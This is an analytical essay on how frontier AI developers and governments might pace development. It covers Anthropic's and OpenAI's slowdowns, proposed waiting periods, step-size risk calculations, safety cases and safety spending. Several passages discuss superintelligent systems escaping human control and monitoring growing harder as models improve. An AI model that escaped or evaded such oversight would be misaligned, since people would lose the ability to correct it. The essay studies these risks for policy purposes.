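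Four chief executives agreed on a direction without changing what customers could buy that autumn. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases do not prove that the endorsements were insincere. Anthropic had almost certainly finished training Opus 5.5 before the essay came out, and a company can slow its next training run while it sells the results of the last one.

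Even so, two companies slowed some of their work on their own. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

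Firms in the first version of the game would have done neither. The companies may fear a disaster more than that version assumes, or expect to lose little in six weeks. Anthropic passed at least part of Sacks's test, but the test is a poor one, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still have good reason not to slow down first.

### The proposals of 30 November

On 30 November the two companies asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent tests and audits, and the 60-to-90-day waiting period. He also wanted it to require evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, and limits on progress when safeguards lag behind. The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση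 μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run the tests, and the authorities could block a model's training or use in some circumstances.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold. They want shared standards to avoid "putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Tech Trenches objects that the proposal names no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

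Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that only a legal requirement can ensure that every company complies. In terms of the game, this would add a penalty for racing. OpenAI's proposal would make progress depend on proof of safety, but OpenAI also says it wants many firms to succeed rather than one winner.

A smaller gap between winning and losing could itself reduce the pressure to race. Suppose the winner of the two-firm game gets 60, the loser gets 40, and a disaster means a loss of 100. A firm with a cautious rival can then expect 48 if it stays cautious and 47.6 if it speeds up, so two cautious firms would each have a slight reason to stay that way. OpenAI has not explained how it would create such a market, and a company that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions may not believe that second place will pay nearly as well as first.

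### Can outsiders check?

Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run means much, because the company sets both the dates and the standard for resuming. Outsiders never saw the original date and will not see when the run begins. The 14-day trial also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

There is some outside evidence of the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October stock-market filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. METR had evaluators inside the company from August to October. Such evaluators could check computing records to confirm a pause, but only if the company lets them see the relevant evidence and publish their conclusions. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.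 Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves "as a complete solution".

### Who would write the rules, and who would gain?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can create a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares. He questions whether the industry should police itself. Sacks calls the November plan regulatory capture, because large companies can more easily afford the fixed costs of compliance than firms that make many small, customised models.

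Amodei answers that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This protects most small firms, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, which would pay for the same tests and delays with far less money. However, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually make the race safer. A rule that keeps out competitors could therefore reduce the risk of disaster while giving a few companies more power, an effect the model leaves out.

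Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part, and in November Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz strongly supports this position, along with Amodei's demand that companies remain liable for harm they cause even when they comply with the law.

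Regulators can also get things wrong. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An agency might block a harmless model, approve a dangerous one or use its power for political ends. Independent testers and court appeals could limit these errors, but would also slow a decision that may be urgent. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a similar warning when he signed the employees' letter, saying that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

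Some politicians object that the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

### Rivals in China

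Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. He argues that a longer delay would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead. The delay Lifland expects from the proposed waiting period would be shorter than that lead but could use up most of it.

Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and guarding model weights against theft. Mowshowitz agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead. Whether it can do so for long depends on how quickly Chinese developers find substitutes.

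*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is hard to justify even when a rival might race and a government cares only about its own national interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That outcome is possible in the two-firm game if both sides fear disaster enough, but each government would still want a way to check what the other was doing.

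So far neither government has embraced a slowdown. Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Trump has also argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay Congress had passed no new law. Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January. That may improve the chances of a bill, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

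China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The reaction suggests that it is hard to get China to cooperate while denying it chips. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but if they increase enmity by the same proportion, the leader will be no more careful than before. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and in September the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

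## How large a step should a developer take before stopping to check?

A developer that has settled on an overall pace must still decide how far to go between checks. It could multiply its effective compute by eight and then test, or it could test after each doubling. Both routes can end at the same model, but the second gives the developer two extra chances to stop and requires more testing and delay.

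Gamblers and investors face a similar problem, which they call risk-sizing. They decide how much to stake on one step or project based on its odds and its worst possible outcome.

### Betting only part of the money

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much gamblers should stake if they can bet again and again at favourable odds and want their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. His formula is

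f = p − (1 − p)/b

where f is the fraction of their wealth to stake, p is the chance of winning and b is the winnings per unit staked. At even odds (b = 1) and a 60% chance of winning, f = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the gambler should stake a fifth of whatever money is left each time.

Staking everything on each bet gives the highest average return, 20% a bet, but a single loss wipes the gambler out. The chance of winning ten bets in a row is 0.6%. The gambler's wealth typically grows by about 2% a bet if they stake 20% of it each time, but slowly shrinks if they stake 40%, even though every bet is favourable.

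Overestimating the odds has much the same effect as deliberately staking too much. If the true chance of winning is 55%, a gambler who believes it is 60% and stakes a fifth of their money each time makes roughly nothing in the long run. Cautious investors therefore often stake half the amount given by the formula, which in the first example still yields three quarters of the growth.

A developer can learn from this that a good bet may still be too large, and that someone unsure of the odds should bet less. But the formula itself does not apply, because a gambler who stakes 20% of their money can lose only that 20%. A developer that commits 20% of its computing budget to a training run could lose far more than the budget, and so could people who had no say in the decision. Taking a smaller step makes the worst outcome less likely, but it doesn't cap the loss the way a smaller bet does.

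The formula also stops being useful when even the smallest step could lose everything. Kelly's gambler maximises the average logarithm of wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so any chance of total ruin outweighs every possible gain. Applied to AI, the rule would forbid every step that carried such a chance, including steps that would make people safer overall.

A more usable rule is to cap the chance that a single step, meaning one training run or release, causes an irreversible failure. The cap has to be low because the risk adds up over successive steps. For instance, if society would accept a 1% chance of such a failure over 100 steps, each step could carry only about a 0.01% chance.

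### How far a model can overshoot

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer scores its models on a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Its safeguards are adequate until a model scores 20 points higher than the current one. The developer expects each doubling of effective compute to raise the score by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of doublings should raise it by 2 to 8 points. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total rise grows only with the square root of the number of doublings.

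| Increase in effective compute before the next test | Expected rise | Standard deviation | Chance of passing the limit unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 points | 3.0 points | Less than 1 in a million |
| 4 times | 10 points | 4.2 points | 0.9% |
| 8 times | 15 points | 5.2 points | 17% |
| 16 times | 20 points | 6.0 points | 50% |

The chance of passing the limit is about 18 times higher with an eightfold step than with a fourfold step. A developer that looked only at the forecast would think the eightfold step safe, because the forecast is 5 points below the limit.

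A model that exceeds the limit will not necessarily cause a disaster. If it has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible failure before anyone notices, the fourfold step has a hazard just under the 0.01% ceiling. The eightfold step has a hazard of 0.17%, about 17 times the ceiling.

The errors may not be independent, because a new training method could make every doubling more productive than expected. The errors would then add up in full, and the chance of passing the limit would rise to about 5% for a fourfold step and 29% for an eightfold one. Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. If they score it 5 points too low, the limit is only 15 points away, and a fourfold step has a 12% chance of passing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and lists only seven that commit to eliciting a model's full capabilities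 during testing.

The step should also shrink as the limit gets closer, just as Kelly's gambler bets less after losing money. To keep the chance of passing the limit at 1%, the developer can take a fourfold step from 20 points away, but only a 1.7-fold step from 10 points and a 1.2-fold step from 5. A developer that keeps testing at every doubling has a 5% chance of passing the limit from 10 points away and a 50% chance from 5.

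### From compute intervals to capability thresholds

The first company policies required tests at fixed intervals. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required them at every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, required tests at least once per doubling, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

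Another early commentary, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, favoured the shorter interval. It cited research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous ability might likewise appear within a threefold increase and go unnoticed between two of Anthropic's tests. One case doesn't show how often abilities emerge this quickly, but it is a good reason to distrust a forecast of steady progress like the one in the invented example.

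Effective compute has since become a less useful guide, because a developer can make a model more capable with better tools or further training, without a new pretraining run. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to keep up with such frequent updates, using automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews.

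OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

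OpenAI applied the second rule in August 2026, when it concluded that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it used smaller runs to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This was sensible, because the company took a smaller step when it became less sure how great the danger was.

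Most policies now use thresholds of this kind. By December 2025, nine of the twelve policies METR compared specified when or how often to test. Eight included conditions for halting development, and the other four had none.

A threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low for models that existed on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to give the developer time to prepare, and a company that debates for months whether its models have crossed it loses much of that time.

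### What a developer has to show before it continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is safe enough to proceed. It has to include the reasons the evidence supports that conclusion, unlike a test score. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

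In its September 2026 call for safety documentation before frontier RL runs, OpenAI describes a full safety case as an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how the procedure gives several people the power to object. One colleague must write a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

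Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. If any one of them can stop the run, the company catches the flaw 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% if it requires a majority. But if each reviewer also wrongly objects to a sound run 10% of the time, the single-veto rule stops 27% of sound runs, compared with about 3% under majority voting. OpenAI's rule makes sense when an unsafe run would do far more harm than a delay. But all the reviewers work for the company, and if they share its assumptions they will tend to miss the same flaws.

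The procedure continues after the run begins. OpenAI must have a plan to pause all affected training if it discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, and a run stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time. The senior leader in charge is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI also includes safety in performance reviews, which gives that leader a personal reason to take a colleague's dissent seriously.

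In November, OpenAI added safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*). The company had already made an alignment test mandatory for Astra before wider internal use (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

Stage reviews address a danger that compute intervals miss, because the same model can do more harm when thousands of employees use it than when a few researchers do. But a model may also become much more capable while it stays in research, without reaching the next review. OpenAI therefore needs its documentation for training runs as well as its reviews between stages.

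### Are these really safety cases?

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several other dangerous industries later adopted them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the name and basic idea but left out much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that safety cases for AI mostly begin with a finished model and infer that it is safe to deploy because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. Feakins and colleagues would have AI developers start the safety case earlier, by identifying possible hazards, setting an acceptable level of risk and considering how the choice of data or training method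 affects those hazards. The developer would then keep the case up to date until it retired the model.

They also criticise how people construct the arguments. One published framework offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. They object to a separate safety case for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at another. They also reject the suggestion that an organisation's culture matters only for weak systems, because they think a careful organisation matters more when a model is more capable and less transparent.

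Without these methods, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to confirm a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk collected throughout development.

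OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this criticism. They apply before training continues and cover the data and rewards that shape a model, and the written dissent makes it harder to treat the document as a formality. But they start with reinforcement learning, after pretraining has determined much of what the model can do.

The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can calculate how a thicker wing will behave, while AI developers often cannot predict how a new set of training tasks will change a model. A record of careful decisions would therefore give less assurance about an AI model than about an aircraft. The critics are right that tests alone are a weak basis for a safety case, but developers will have to rely heavily on tests until they understand their methods better.

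People also disagree about whether safety cases should set the pace. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that in September Amodei suggested checkpoints at which a model that reached a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Lifland would rather cap the computation companies use for AI research, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid contested judgments about whether to block a model. An inspector can measure computation without making that judgment, but a cap would also slow harmless research and do little about a dangerous model that a company had already built.

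### Could developers work to a numerical limit?

Nuclear regulators state some of their limits on risk as numbers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years.

Engineers estimate the risk of a rare reactor accident by breaking it into steps, because nobody can run a reactor for 10,000 years to measure the risk directly. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the main cooling system then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in ten. That sequence should happen about once in a million years. Engineers add up the results for all the sequences they can think of. They also have to look for events that could disable several systems at once, since a flood that stops both cooling systems would make the true risk much higher.

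AI developers lack most of the information needed for such a calculation. Pumps and valves have long failure records, but a new model has none, and both the model and its attackers can adapt to the safeguards. A good track record would not help much, because a developer would need about 30,000 steps without an irreversible failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of one was below 0.01% per step.

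In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered how to bring numerical limits on risk to AI. A limit might cap how much an AI system may increase the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They thought these limits were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

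That is a reasonable compromise. In the earlier example, the 0.01% ceiling led to a fourfold step, which staff could follow without recalculating the chance of catastrophe every week. Setting the ceiling also revealed the most important assumption, a 1% chance that a model past the limit would cause an irreversible failure. If that chance were 10%, the fourfold step would carry about nine times the risk the ceiling allows.

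Current rules come close to this approach, but they set no numerical limit on risk and largely leave companies to decide what level is acceptable. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, companies should define measurable levels of risk in terms of capabilities and may include risk estimates, according to METR. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. In nuclear power, a public regulator sets the acceptable level of risk, which is fairer because the people who would suffer from an accident are not the ones who profit from the plant.

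### Faster research and longer steps

A developer that tests on fixed dates takes larger steps between tests when its research speeds up. This has probably happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much the company's own models were speeding up its research.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Anthropic's researchers still mostly used models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter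 more.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. The benchmarks may also overstate improvement in less tidy work, because they mainly contain tasks with answers that are easy to check.

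In informal polls, employees gave a much higher figure, saying Anthropic's best internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for an experiment to finish, so the company as a whole speeds up much less.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended this by saying the details could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a real danger, but without the evidence the public knows roughly how fast one company is moving and very little about why.

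Even a rough estimate of the speedup affects how large a step a developer should take. Suppose the developer in the earlier example tests every six months, which at its old pace meant one doubling between tests. If it now moves twice as fast but keeps the same schedule, it makes two doublings between tests, and the chance of passing the limit undetected rises from almost nothing to about 1%. At three times the old pace, the top of METR's range, the chance is 17%.

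METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems are used to build more capable successors, which are then used the same way. One year of acceleration at one company is weak evidence for a date, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that bottlenecks may appear. But a developer that waits for a firmer estimate may get it too late to act.

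### Waiting before using a new model

Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a new model to improve later ones. He intends this as a way to set a limit on recursive self-improvement, which he describes as a spectrum. At one end, models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow.

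Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that even a delay as short as the company's 14-day trial prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Under his proposal, an agency could later extend the waiting period substantially.

How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much better the new model is at research than the one it replaces. Suppose, to use an invented number, that the model after the new one would take 180 days to develop with the old model's help. Researchers use the old model until the waiting period ends, then switch to the new one.

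| Waiting period | Development time if the new model doubles research speed | Development time if it multiplies speed by ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

When a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays development by only a week. When it makes research ten times faster, a 90-day wait makes development take more than five times as long. A waiting period therefore has little effect on ordinary progress but greatly slows a sudden acceleration, which is when people most need time to check.

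Lifland's more detailed model shows the same modest effect at today's speeds. It predicts that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, while its other research continues, will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low.

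A developer still has to use the extra time well. Amodei said that the pretraining delay had helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Without knowing how serious those issues were, we can't say how much safer the company became.

Anthropic's exemption for safety work is sensible in principle, because it gives safety researchers a two-week head start with the best model available. But much research improves both safety and capabilities. When OpenAI trained its long-running model to remember instructions better, the model became both safer and more useful. A company could classify such work as safety research and use the new model for it from the first day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by deciding doubtful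 cases, or by checking afterwards whether supposed safety projects had improved the next model's capabilities.

The proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a phrase that also needs a definition. If the bar is high, a company could release a series of improvements internally, each too small to trigger a wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every improvement, so a looser rule would cause less delay than estimated. A waiting period also delays the use of a new model without limiting how much more capable it can be than the last one. A company that waited 90 days after every eightfold increase could still pass a dangerous threshold during training, before the waiting period began.

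### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In their November proposal on how far development should go, Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. The limits they propose could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control, as quoted in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

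To measure progress towards a limit, they suggest combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces, so lower is better. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and has published its own models' progress on the measure.

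InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity would therefore have the same problem as compute intervals, because a model could become much more capable while its score hardly changed. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI published, because they come from the company's internal code.

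The proposed first threshold is more promising. OpenAI wants to base it on whether developers can still monitor what a model does, because the company has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. A week earlier, Pachocki called for developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold. This would tie the size of a step to how well people can see its results. In the step-size example, a developer with a less accurate test had to take smaller steps to keep the risk the same, and a developer that could no longer measure the ability would have no basis for taking another step.

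OpenAI has not said what level of monitoring would be good enough, and Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may exceed people.

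## How much is spent on safety, and how much should be?

How much a developer should spend on checks and waiting periods depends on whose losses count. A company could lose everything it is worth in a catastrophe, but the public could lose far more. It therefore helps to work out what society should be willing to pay before looking at what companies spend.

### What removing the risk is worth

American government agencies value each life that a safety policy is expected to save at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of the country's output per head (about $85,000). Paying that in equal parts over 20 years would cost each person $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per head.

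But the $100,000 is worth spending only if it removes the risk. If it cut the risk from 1% to 0.9%, people would be paying $100,000 for $10,000 worth of safety.

Smaller sums would be worthwhile even if they reduced risk much less. Spending $85 per person in the United States, or about $29 billion in total, would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.00085 percentage points.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) models how much people should spend to make AI safer, assuming that its development will go ahead. His benchmark is the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3%, though he doubts that 4% was the ideal amount.

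In the model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which they face a single risk of extinction. With no spending, that risk is δ₀. Money can remove at most a fraction φ of it, with diminishing returns, so spending x leaves a risk of

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where α measures how well the money works. In the main case δ₀ is 1%, half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, leaving 0.75%. People spend on safety until another dollar would be worth more to them as consumption.

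In his main case, Jones calculates that spending should be 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. The table gives his results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
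| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also drew the assumptions at random ten million times. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the draws, where the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

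These shares are hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 a year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but the third of a percentage point of risk it removes is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones's March 2025 draft appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of consumption, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is.

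If we count the full cost, optimal spending under the same formula is zero for a 1% risk, about 8% of GDP a year for a 5% risk, and 15.8% for a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Spending several percent of GDP can therefore still be justified, but only with those higher estimates.

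The case for spending also depends on how much the money reduces risk, which nobody has measured. If spending a year's GDP removed a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected formula would not justify any spending, even at a 5% risk. But the formula may underestimate the benefit of the first few billion dollars, which could pay for the easiest and most useful work.

Neither the simple sum nor Jones's main case gives any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism’s Limited Role* that, even without that weight, standard cost-benefit analysis implies governments should spend much more to prevent catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics.

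A company left to itself will spend less on safety than society would want. Anthropic's stock-market value settled at around $1.3 trillion after its first days of trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Removing a 1% risk of losing that value is worth up to $13 billion to its shareholders. Removing a 1% risk of death, valued at $100,000 per person, is worth about $34 trillion to the 340 million people in the United States. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research.

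### A third of the budget, a fifth of the chips

The best-known proposal for how much developers should spend on safety comes from *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, published in *Science* in 2024 by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The paper calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation like Jones's. Outsiders could easily check whether companies met it if they published their budgets, but it doesn't reflect whether a safety team could use the money well. A company that multiplied its safety budget by five in a year might struggle to hire enough good researchers, and could relabel existing work to reach the target.

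OpenAI had made a narrower promise in July 2023. It pledged 20% of the computation it had secured by then, over four years, to its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge fixed an amount of computation, not a share of what the company would use later. For example, a hypothetical company that had secured 100 units could keep such a promise by giving its safety team 5 units a year for four years. If the company used 50 units in the first year and 1,000 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 10% to 0.5%.

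OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received anything close to the promised share. The public learned this from employees and reporters because OpenAI had not committed to reporting on the pledge.

### What the companies disclose

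The most direct measurement so far comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6% of the computation the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) says that safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations.

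Anthropic calls both figures conservative. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company considers computation an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. For example, an interpretability researcher may spend a month on a small model, while a colleague in pretraining uses thousands of chips in an afternoon. A single week is also a poor sample, because the safety share would look lower during a big training run and higher just after one. Anthropic would have to publish the share regularly to show whether it was rising or falling.

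There is no comparable figure for money. Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. We can roughly estimate the spending on computation, which excludes salaries. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on computation for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Safety's share for those six months would be about $360 million if it received 6% throughout, or nearly $2 billion if it received a third.

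Anthropic could easily afford the larger amount. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But the company says customers want more computation than it has, so giving more chips to safety means giving fewer to customers or to other research.

Even less data is available on staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 but did not say how many worked on safety. It later began moving well over 100 people, about 2% of its workforce, towards security, alignment and monitoring. Anthropic has suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable figures for the share of their computation, money or staff devoted to safety.

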